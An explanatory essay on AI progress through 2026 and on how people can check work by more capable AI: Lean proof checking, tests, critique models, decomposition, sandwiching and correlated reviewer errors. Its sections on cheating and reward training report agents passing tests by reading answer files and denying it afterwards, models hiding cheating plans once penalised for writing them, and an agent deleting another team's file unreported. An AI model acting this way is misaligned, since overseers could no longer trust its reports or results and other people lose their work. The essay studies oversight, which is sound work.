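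The growth in OpenAI's success rate is not obviously slow either. For tasks of a fixed length, a rise from 23% to 46% means the 50% horizon became about three times as long if β is 1, and eight times if it is 0.5. On METR's trend, it would have become four to five times as long over the same seven or eight months. If both horizons keep growing at METR's rate, a twelvefold gap is a delay of about 13 months. Naam is right that the benchmarks overstate what agents can do unaided today, but this does not show that real work will stay out of reach for long. The evidence for that would be stronger if high reliability kept improving as slowly as it seemed to between June and October, since someone has to check everything done by an agent that fails half the time.

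### Work that calls for judgement

Models did poorly in November when METR asked them to design evaluations and score philosophical arguments, though they had improved at designing evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on that task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

It is hard to say how fast such abilities are growing, because METR has only a few of these tasks and the score on each depends on someone's opinion. METR (2026) used five tasks when it tested Opus 5.5 before the model's September release, including one based on a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated. Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and prominent sceptic of rapid AI progress, welcomed the new tasks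 and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that score highest on its index of general capability. The standard of one small research organisation doesn't represent all office work, but managers do apply this kind of standard.

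These weaknesses matter for oversight because much of an overseer's work is assessing arguments and designing good tests. People still seem to have an advantage in some of the skills they need for supervising, though the evidence comes from a handful of tasks and the advantage is shrinking.

### AI that speeds up AI research

All these trends could steepen if AI systems do more of the research that improves them, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Progress keeps accelerating only if the whole loop is strong enough for each round of improvement to lead to a faster one, even with a fixed supply of computing power, and weakness at any stage can prevent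 this.

Labour has clearly grown. Kahn reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for agents, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These figures measure effort, not results, so they do not show that OpenAI's research was four times as fast.

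METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring results. Anthropic let METR's staff interview researchers and see internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

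Outsiders have tried some of those interpretations on the public part of the data. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that it also fits one large jump, when Anthropic introduced its bigger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR argues against a jump alone, but if there was a jump plus a milder acceleration, less of the progress would need to be explained by AI-assisted research. There is a similar dispute about OpenAI, whose models recently improved unusually fast at predicting text. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes this mainly to the company fixing long-standing problems with its largest training runs and applying two years of ordinary human research at once. Neither forum post disproves the feedback account, but both show that progress could have sped up for other reasons. There is better evidence that progress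 has sped up than that AI is driving it.

Computing power is the most discussed limit on the loop. If a research project is half writing code and half waiting for experiments, agents that code ten times as fast would cut it to 55% of its former length, a speed-up of about 1.8. Even instant coding would only double the speed. Researchers can ease this limit by planning experiments more carefully or running smaller ones, and Davidson argues that a doubling of pace at Anthropic already rules out the strictest versions of the view that computing power is a bottleneck. But he thinks it could still become the constraint later. Some improvements may also appear only in very large training runs, and work on small models would miss them.

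Judgement could be another limit. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, decide which ideas and results to pursue, and choose whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. High-level planning is a minimal share of what its researchers delegate. If agents produce ten times as many results but the same few people have to decide which ones to believe, the speed of research will depend on how quickly those people can decide.

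The need for oversight may slow AI progress. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". Chan and colleagues describe an oversight gap, the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automated research may widen this gap by producing more to review while leaving fewer people with first-hand knowledge of the code. It may also narrow the gap, since agents leave detailed logs and can help build checking tools. A company can always remove the bottleneck by checking less, which is a good reason not to count on it to slow progress.

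### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon surpass people at nearly everything. The group relies heavily on METR's time horizons, and Witkin quotes it calling them "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Mowshowitz thinks METR's findings at Anthropic are several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Naam calculates that the scenario's horizons at 80% success are over 100 times as long as those in real work at OpenAI and Google. Both can be right, because Mowshowitz is comparing the pace of research and Naam is comparing the reliability of agents working alone.

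Other dates fall close to these. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. The date is a company's target for its own product, although OpenAI did meet its earlier target for an automated research intern, by its own measurements. *METR Time Horizons* gave a median estimate of three years to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, or around the start of 2029.

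People who follow these measurements closely have often been too cautious in their forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Davidson now expects AI research to become fully automated sooner than he previously did, but thinks progress might or might not keep accelerating after that. Even if it doesn't, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

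In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its effects on the economy to take decades, because organisations have to turn a capability into products, learn to use them and rearrange work around them. Their argument is strongest on adoption, since hospitals, courts and small firms will probably not reorganise as fast as a horizon doubles. It is weaker as a forecast of what the systems can do, given how much they improved in 2026 on freelance projects and unfamiliar games.

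Most of the early dates are for AI research, a field with plenty of checkable work, unusually enthusiastic users and very large budgets. An automated AI researcher in 2028 would not necessarily judge a finding about clouds better than a meteorologist. AI systems already outperform people in programming and mathematics. It is plausible enough to plan for that they will do so across most intellectual work within a few years, though nobody has shown that this will happen. Slow adoption elsewhere would not help the forecasting firm, which has already given the work to its agent.

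## When can people check work they could not have done?

The forecasting firm's engineers may still be able to supervise an agent that programs and reasons better than they do if they can check its work without having its skill. A good check is independent of the agent, meaning the agent can change the verdict only by doing better work. The table lists kinds of checks, roughly from most to least independent.

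| Check | What a pass certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement follows from the accepted axioms | Whether the statement means what people intended |
| Software tests | The program gives the right output for the tested inputs | All other inputs |
| Replication and measurement | The result recurs in data the agent did not choose | Whether it holds in other conditions, and why |
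| Expert reading | A competent reader found no mistake | Mistakes that look right to experts |
| Judgement now, outcome years later | Someone found the case persuasive | Nearly everything, until the outcome arrives |

The details can change the order. Tests that an agent can read and edit are less independent than a rain gauge it cannot reach.

### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. Lean turns a proof into a long chain of elementary inferences, and a small program, the kernel, verifies each one. The MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe this design as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms". The proof can come from a professor or an untrusted AI system, because the kernel rejects any proof with a bad step.

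The kernel does not check whether the statement is the one people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean version looks right, but it allows zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. This error is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement.

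A slip that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately introduced one into Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. He replaced exact equality with a subtraction that stops at zero instead of going negative. This makes 3 + 3 − 20 equal 0, so 3 and 3 count as adding up to 20, and to every other even number from 6 upwards. The proof passed all six kernel checks. In ordinary arithmetic, 3 and 3 gave the right sum for only one of the 999,998 even numbers he tried.

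Lean's comparator tool lets people skip an AI system's proof and read only the statement being proved, along with every definition it relies on. A person puts the intended statement in one file, and the AI system puts its proof in another. The tool then checks that the proof is of that statement, uses only permitted axioms and is accepted by Lean's kernel.

Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that Lean accepted only because of a bug in its kernel. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian writes that the developers pushed a fix an hour after they received the report. The bug could also get past comparator, according to Lean's release notes (2026). A separately written kernel did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit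 a different bug in each kernel.

Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, considers misstated theorems a bigger concern than bugs in Lean. That seems right, because fixing a bug in Lean's kernel protects every later proof, while people have to check each new theorem statement separately.

### Two proofs that VP ≠ VNP

In November 2026, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved a conjecture that Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, the permanent adds up every product that takes one number from each row and column, and the determinant subtracts half of those products instead of adding them. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but the best known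 method for the permanent of an n-by-n grid takes about 2ⁿ steps.

Valiant conjectured that no quick method exists if one may only add, multiply and reuse earlier results. Researchers call such a calculation an algebraic circuit. VP is the class of polynomials with reasonably small circuits, and the permanent is among the hardest members of a larger class, VNP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives the bound in Anthropic's proof, which is that a circuit for the permanent needs a size of at least

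2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c above zero, once n is large. Any fixed power of n, say n^k, equals 2^(k × log n) with logarithms to base 2. Since (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows every multiple of log n, the circuit must outgrow every power of n. OpenAI's proof, released within four hours of Anthropic's, has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Its bound is weaker but still settles the conjecture.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model wrote a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean, with staff helping on presentation. Lean had checked every inference before any mathematician had gone through the proof. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) considers this much more certification than journals normally require.

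People still had to compare the formal statement with Valiant's conjecture. If the Lean definition of a circuit had forbidden the reuse of earlier results, the theorem would have covered only a weaker kind of calculation, and the kernel would still have accepted it. A graduate student in the field could catch that mistake without knowing how to prove the conjecture.

People also had to work out what the result implies. According to the post on Computational Complexity, the result doesn't settle the more famous P versus NP problem, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computers. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) objects that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is still an appeal to authority. That objection applies to anyone who wants to understand why the theorem holds, but an overseer who only needs to know whether it holds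 can reasonably rely on a small public program that many people try to break.

### When the statement itself needs experts

Some statements are far harder to read than Valiant's. Buzzard reports that one formal version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Lean's expert-checked library. In Axiom's machine-checked classification of finite simple groups, the crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

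This is good evidence against careless errors, which tend to turn a true theorem into a false statement that can't be proved. It is much weaker evidence if a developer has trained the system on whether the kernel accepts its work, because training could then favour errors that make proofs easier, like Karazoupis's.

Lean code that comes with a paper does not always cover the paper's main claim. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a manager who assumed that any theorem with Lean code had been proved in Lean would have been wrong about one in eight.

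OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory needed the most expert help to check. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the proof shows that its pure form, without matter, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside physicists and mathematicians examined it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question for them was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

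The formal theorem that OpenAI offered was slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, the submission passed them, and the members accepted the result. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work its construction relied on. A proof-checking kernel could not have detected this, because a proof's validity does not depend on who thought of its ideas.

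### A wrong program that passes its tests

Most software has no formal statement of what it should do, so engineers try it on examples. Suppose the firm asks its agent for a function that takes daily rainfall in millimetres and returns the length of the longest dry spell. The agent writes this:

```python
def longest_dry_spell(rain):
    longest = current = 0
    for mm in rain:
        if mm == 0:
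            current += 1
        else:
            longest = max(longest, current)
            current = 0
    return longest
```

An engineer has supplied four tests, and the program passes all of them: it returns 2 for `[0, 0, 5]`, 3 for `[3, 0, 0, 0, 1]`, 0 for `[4, 2]` and 2 for `[0, 2, 0, 0, 7]`. But it records a dry spell only when rain ends it, and every test list ends with rain. For a farmer who had 6 mm of rain and then four dry days, `[6, 0, 0, 0, 0]`, it returns 0 instead of 4 because the dry spell hasn't ended yet.

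A better test is to run the program on a list and on its reverse, since the longest dry spell has the same length in both. The program returns 0 for the farmer's list and 4 for its reverse, so it has a bug. An engineer can run this test on a million random lists without working out any of the answers. She still has to decide whether a day with 0.1 mm of rain counts as dry, just as the mathematicians had to decide what their theorem should state.

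METR's finding that maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed a benchmark's tests suggests that such gaps are common.

### How often agents cheat

The dry-spell bug could be an honest mistake, but an agent trained to pass tests may also learn to pass them without solving the problem, for instance by storing the four expected answers and returning them. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 runs in which 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks legitimately. In the other passes, they used shortcuts such as looking up published solutions or reading answer files left in the test system.

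The strictest instructions not to cheat, which warned of automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated, and the instructions increased cheating in four models. Asking models afterwards whether they cheated is also unreliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

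The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It covers newer models and more ordinary tasks, and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and filed no report.

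These rates depend on the choice of scenarios, so a firm cannot assume that they apply to its own work. The differences between models are still large enough to influence which one it buys. Even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, an agent given 500 tasks in a night would cheat on about four, and the test results alone would not show which ones.

### Fresh data and expert readers

The firm needs measurements to check the agent's cloud finding. It can compare new forecasts with the weather, which the agent cannot influence. The test needs new weather because a method that fit the old data by luck would fit it again. Suppose the agent tried twenty useless methods, each with a 5% chance of looking good by accident. The chance that at least one looked good is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the firm tests the reported method on a new season by the same standard, a useless method has only a 5% chance of passing.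 A pass still would not show that the method works in another climate.

When no proof checker or measurement is available, people rely on expert readers, who can often verify results they could not have found. Aaronson describes a new method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Researchers had looked for decades for a method this fast that does not use randomness. GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas, and the three human authors carefully verified the work and then simplified it.

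Experts also skip steps that look obvious. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a well-known proof that depends on a quantity being less than 1. This isn't true for short inputs, which people ignore on paper but must handle in Lean. Such gaps are usually harmless, but a sign error led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's October papers, none of which had Lean code.

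### Rewarding steps or answers

Developers who use checks to train a model can reward it for a correct final answer or for each sound step of its reasoning. Answers are easier to check, but rewarding correct answers also rewards bad methods that happen to produce them. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, and a teacher who marks only the answer will encourage him to do it again.

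*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, is the best-known early comparison of checking each step of a solution with checking only the final answer. Raters labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems. The researchers trained one reward model on those labels and another on whether final answers were correct. Each chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, against 72.4% for the one trained on answers. The two had different training data, but a smaller and better-controlled comparison also favoured steps. The researchers did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the study did not test what happens when a model is trained to score well with a reward model that judges steps.

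Later work was less favourable to step rewards. In its January 2025 report on R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek said it had tried them and given up because steps were hard to define and to check, and the model could easily exploit the judge. Its R1-Zero model, trained with automatic checks of final answers and formatting, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a mathematics contest. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI also found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing them down.

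Rewarding correct answers has limits, because a bad argument can reach a correct answer and many problems have no short answer to check. DeepSeek gave these reasons in November 2025 for training DeepSeekMath-V2 with a second model that graded entire proofs. Together, the results favour rewarding answers when only the answer matters and judging the reasoning when people will rely on the argument. In Lean, a proof passes only if every step does, so there is little need to choose between the two.

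### When checking is as hard as doing

These successes don't show that checking is always easier than doing. The P versus NP problem is a formal version of the question of whether checking is easier. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) informally describes P = NP as meaning that everything efficiently verifiable is efficiently computable. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are much easier to check than to find. But NP includes only problems whose correct answers come with evidence that a computer can check quickly, and plenty of work has no such evidence.

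Even for problems in NP, where a "yes" answer can be checked quickly, a "no" answer may not be. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but nobody knows a comparably short way to prove that a sudoku-like puzzle has none when the grid can be arbitrarily large.

Claims about long-run safety are more like the claim that no solution exists. As in Wei's example of a diet of bison and broccoli, they take far longer to check than to make. One disaster would show that the forecasting agent is unsafe, but no single observation could show that it will stay safe for ten years. If it makes no serious error in n independent trials, the firm can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a rate below one in a million would therefore take about three million flawless trials, all representative of the conditions the agent will meet. Those conditions will change over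 ten years, and an agent that recognises tests may behave differently outside them. A formal proof would not avoid the problem, because someone would first have to define "causes no serious harm" precisely.

Research strategy is hard to check for a different reason. Suppose the agent advises the firm to spend three years on satellite measurements of clouds instead of better ground sensors. The managers can fund only one programme, so they won't see how the other would have turned out. Luck can also affect the result, and one result every three years is too little to show whose advice is good. An expert could work through the options herself, but checking the plan would then take about as much skill and effort as making it.

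The managers can still check parts of the plan, such as its budget or its account of earlier studies. They can also ask for predictions that can be tested early, for example that the first six months of satellite data will reduce forecast errors by a tenth. If that prediction fails, they have good reason to reconsider the plan. If it succeeds, they have learned something about the first six months but much less about the rest of the plan.

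## Can critiques and smaller steps help people judge hard work?

The forecasting firm's agent advised spending three years on satellite measurements of clouds, and the managers can't fully check that advice without doing about as much work as the agent did. Researchers have proposed two ways to make such judgements easier. In decomposition, people split a hard question into parts small enough to judge. In critique, an AI system points out possible flaws in the work, and a person checks whether each one is real. Both methods use AI to help people oversee AI, so how well they work depends on the quality of that help.

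### Splitting a hard question

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei turned decomposition into a training method called iterated amplification. A person breaks a question into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of an AI model, and combines their answers into an answer to the original question. The model then trains on that answer. At first the model answers at random, so it can learn to answer only questions the person can answer alone. Once it has learned to answer those, the person can use its answers to work out slightly harder questions, which the model learns to answer next.

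One of their five test tasks was to work out where an item ends up when the same reshuffling of 64 items is repeated many times. To find its position after 32 shuffles, one can ask for its position after 16, then where an item starting there would be after 16 more. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split each task, while training on correct answers took tens of millions. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiments don't show whether people can split real problems, as the researchers acknowledge.

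In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a related method for judging finished work, called recursive reward modelling. People first train assistants on tasks they can judge unaided. They then use those assistants to evaluate a more capable agent, which can help evaluate the next one. To train an agent to write a fantasy novel, for example, a person might use assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop. The assistants' tasks have to be simpler than writing the novel, and together they have to cover everything that matters. If nobody assesses whether the novel is dull, training may well produce a dull one, even if its grammar is excellent.

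### How small errors add up

The firm's managers could split the agent's advice into three questions:

- Would satellite data improve forecasts more than better ground sensors would?
- Is the improvement worth the cost?
- Can the firm carry out the plan in three years?

The managers could split the first question into how much of the present forecast error comes from clouds, how much of that error satellites could remove, and how much of it sensors could remove. They could then split each of these into three questions that one person can settle in an afternoon, such as whether a study the agent cites measured rainfall or only cloud cover. Doing the same with the other two original questions would give 27 small questions in total.

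Suppose a checker answers each small question correctly 95% of the time. The chance of getting all 27 right is 0.95²⁷, or about 25%. With 99% accuracy per question, the chance rises to 76%, and raising it to 95% would require about 99.8% accuracy per question. Someone also has to combine the answers at 13 points in the tree. If each of those steps is 95% reliable too, the chance that all 40 judgements are right is 13%.

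This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the conclusion. A real tree can tolerate some errors. If three subquestions test the same point in different ways and the managers go with the majority, 95% accuracy on each gives 99.3% accuracy on the point, so the error rate can fall on the way up the tree. But the majority will be wrong if all three answers rely on the same faulty satellite record.

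Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes would grow from one generation of assistants to the next. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of questions, because each answer depended on several correct answers from the level below.

### Using AI to find flaws

A critique is useful when confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. An engineer reading the dry-spell program might miss its bug. If a critic points out that the program returns 0 for `[6, 0, 0, 0, 0]`, she can confirm it in seconds. But if the critic finds nothing, she still doesn't know whether the program is correct.

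In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries that covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Raters found about 50% more flaws in the summaries when they had up to eight of the model's critiques than when they worked alone.

A longer list of complaints could contain more false ones, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect. Raters found the intended flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The summary writers judged 71% of the assisted complaints valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. The critiques therefore helped, but raters still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

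OpenAI later tried this on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-family model called CriticGPT. Contractors added subtle bugs to programs ChatGPT had written, and were asked to make sure that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience in Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On programs with naturally occurring errors, contractors who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the model's to a person's 63% of the time.

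CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivia much more often than people did. The researchers could adjust this by having it generate many possible critiques and choosing the one with the highest total:

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

A higher λ favours longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also raised more false alarms. The researchers didn't know which balance of the two would be best for training. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and they made fewer false claims because they could delete its bad comments.

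They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, people who reviewed the answer with its critique lowered their rating substantially in 24% of cases. When second raters checked "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Some of that difference comes from CriticGPT selecting which answers people reviewed, but picking out answers that are more likely to be flawed is also useful.

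Most of the programs were short, and the researchers did not study bugs spread across many lines. They also did not test whether training on the improved judgements would produce a better programming model.

### The sandwiching experiment

When researchers plant flaws, they know what a good judge should find. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, relies on experts to check the results instead. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than ordinary participants in some respects but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable results from the model without expert help, and the experts judge the results only at the end. The participants are in much the same position as people overseeing a superhuman system, except that the experts can tell them afterwards when they were wrong.

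Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, using multiple-choice questions with known answers in place of live experts. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions at school, university and professional level, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little time to read the whole story.

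| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates, no five-minute limit) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

These results come from only four people per task. The researchers left out a fifth person in each group who, without help, had beaten the model's best score. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which overseers of a superhuman system would not. When the participants' combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, they were right only 81% of the time.

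Careful questioning may explain less of the improvement than it seems to. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the MMLU conversations and found that participants did worse when they had more than one exchange with the model. The researchers suggest that participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

By a rough calculation, this strategy could explain the whole MMLU gain. If people scored 57.2% by knowing some answers and guessing among four options on the rest, they knew about 43% of the answers. Accepting the model's answer on the other 57% of questions, at its average accuracy of 57.2%, would bring them to about 76%, close to the 75.4% they scored. This estimate is somewhat high, since questions that people can't answer are probably harder for the model too. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives only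 72%, but participants scored 76.8%, so they probably checked some of the model's answers. Several reported asking the model for quotations and looking them up in the story.

If a system knew everything its overseers knew, accepting its answer whenever they didn't know would not be oversight. Recchia and colleagues tested something closer to that case, with 192 people and questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's initial answers were right 75% of the time. People scored about 56% before talking to it and 71% afterwards, so they would have done better to accept its initial answers every time. The experiment used an old chatbot and only four questions per person, but it shows that a method can make people more accurate without making them useful as a check on the model.

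### Reviewers in routine use

AI critics have since become ordinary tools, especially for code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI reviewer checks every proposed code change at OpenAI. By October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. Unlike CriticGPT, it can search the whole codebase and run programs, which helped it find more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

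OpenAI chose to let the reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would waste an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to losing ten minutes. A comment is worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would waste only five minutes, the comment isn't worth making even if it is certainly right. For training a model, Trębacz and colleagues recommend accepting more false alarms to catch more bugs, since no programmer has to read them.

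*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that approves and merges some simpler code changes without human review and sends riskier ones to people. OpenAI uses AI to review what agents do as well as what they write. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or refuses actions that would take a coding agent outside its permitted workspace.

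Users' complaints resemble those about CriticGPT. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 53% reported comments that were too wordy or complex, and 39% reported too many comments. About a third said the AI reviewer made mistakes because it lacked knowledge that the project's programmers had never written down. Many developers now give their AI reviewers project-specific instructions.

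Scientific reviewing is at an earlier stage. The AI conference AAAI tried AI-written reviews of its submissions, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that authors and reviewers preferred them to human reviews on technical accuracy. But the AI system misread some equations and tables, and had trouble distinguishing serious problems from minor ones.

A reviewer's popularity with users is weak evidence that it catches important problems. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested leading models on pairs of machine-learning research plans that were identical except for one planted flaw. The models often failed to pick the sounder plan, and their choice could depend on which plan came first. They also favoured specific detail and conventional methods, even when those were the source of the flaw. Real reviewing is harder because the reviewer has no corrected copy to compare against. The forecasting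 firm could use such a reviewer to list possible problems with the cloud experiment, but a review that found no problems would be poor evidence that the experiment was sound.

A critique can also narrow what people notice. In a trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a research paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to establish the effect, but if it is real, having more people read the same critique adds little independent judgement.

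### Work that does not come apart

Some flaws appear only when the parts are considered together. Ten files may each look correct and still fail when combined. A novel may be tedious even if every chapter is competent. The satellite plan could pass all 27 questions and still be wrong for the firm because it depends on the same two engineers as another project.

Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting a task doesn't have to be efficient or complete. If a person with ten copies of a model does even slightly better than one copy, the model can learn from the difference. They also point out that organisations often manage work that no single member could do. This reply is reasonable for training, where small gains can build up over many rounds. It is less helpful to managers who have to approve one plan, because a slightly better judgement may still be wrong.

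### Shared blind spots

A critic adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the system it is checking. At OpenAI, the code writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model trained for different tasks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which two models judge the same claims. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept a given false claim is:

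p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both models. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises that to about 2.5%, five times as many, although neither model has become less accurate.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five sets of claims. On average, pairs of models both accepted about 13% of the false claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. A critic and the system it reviews may make even more similar errors, since the models in this study judged fixed claims and not each other's work.

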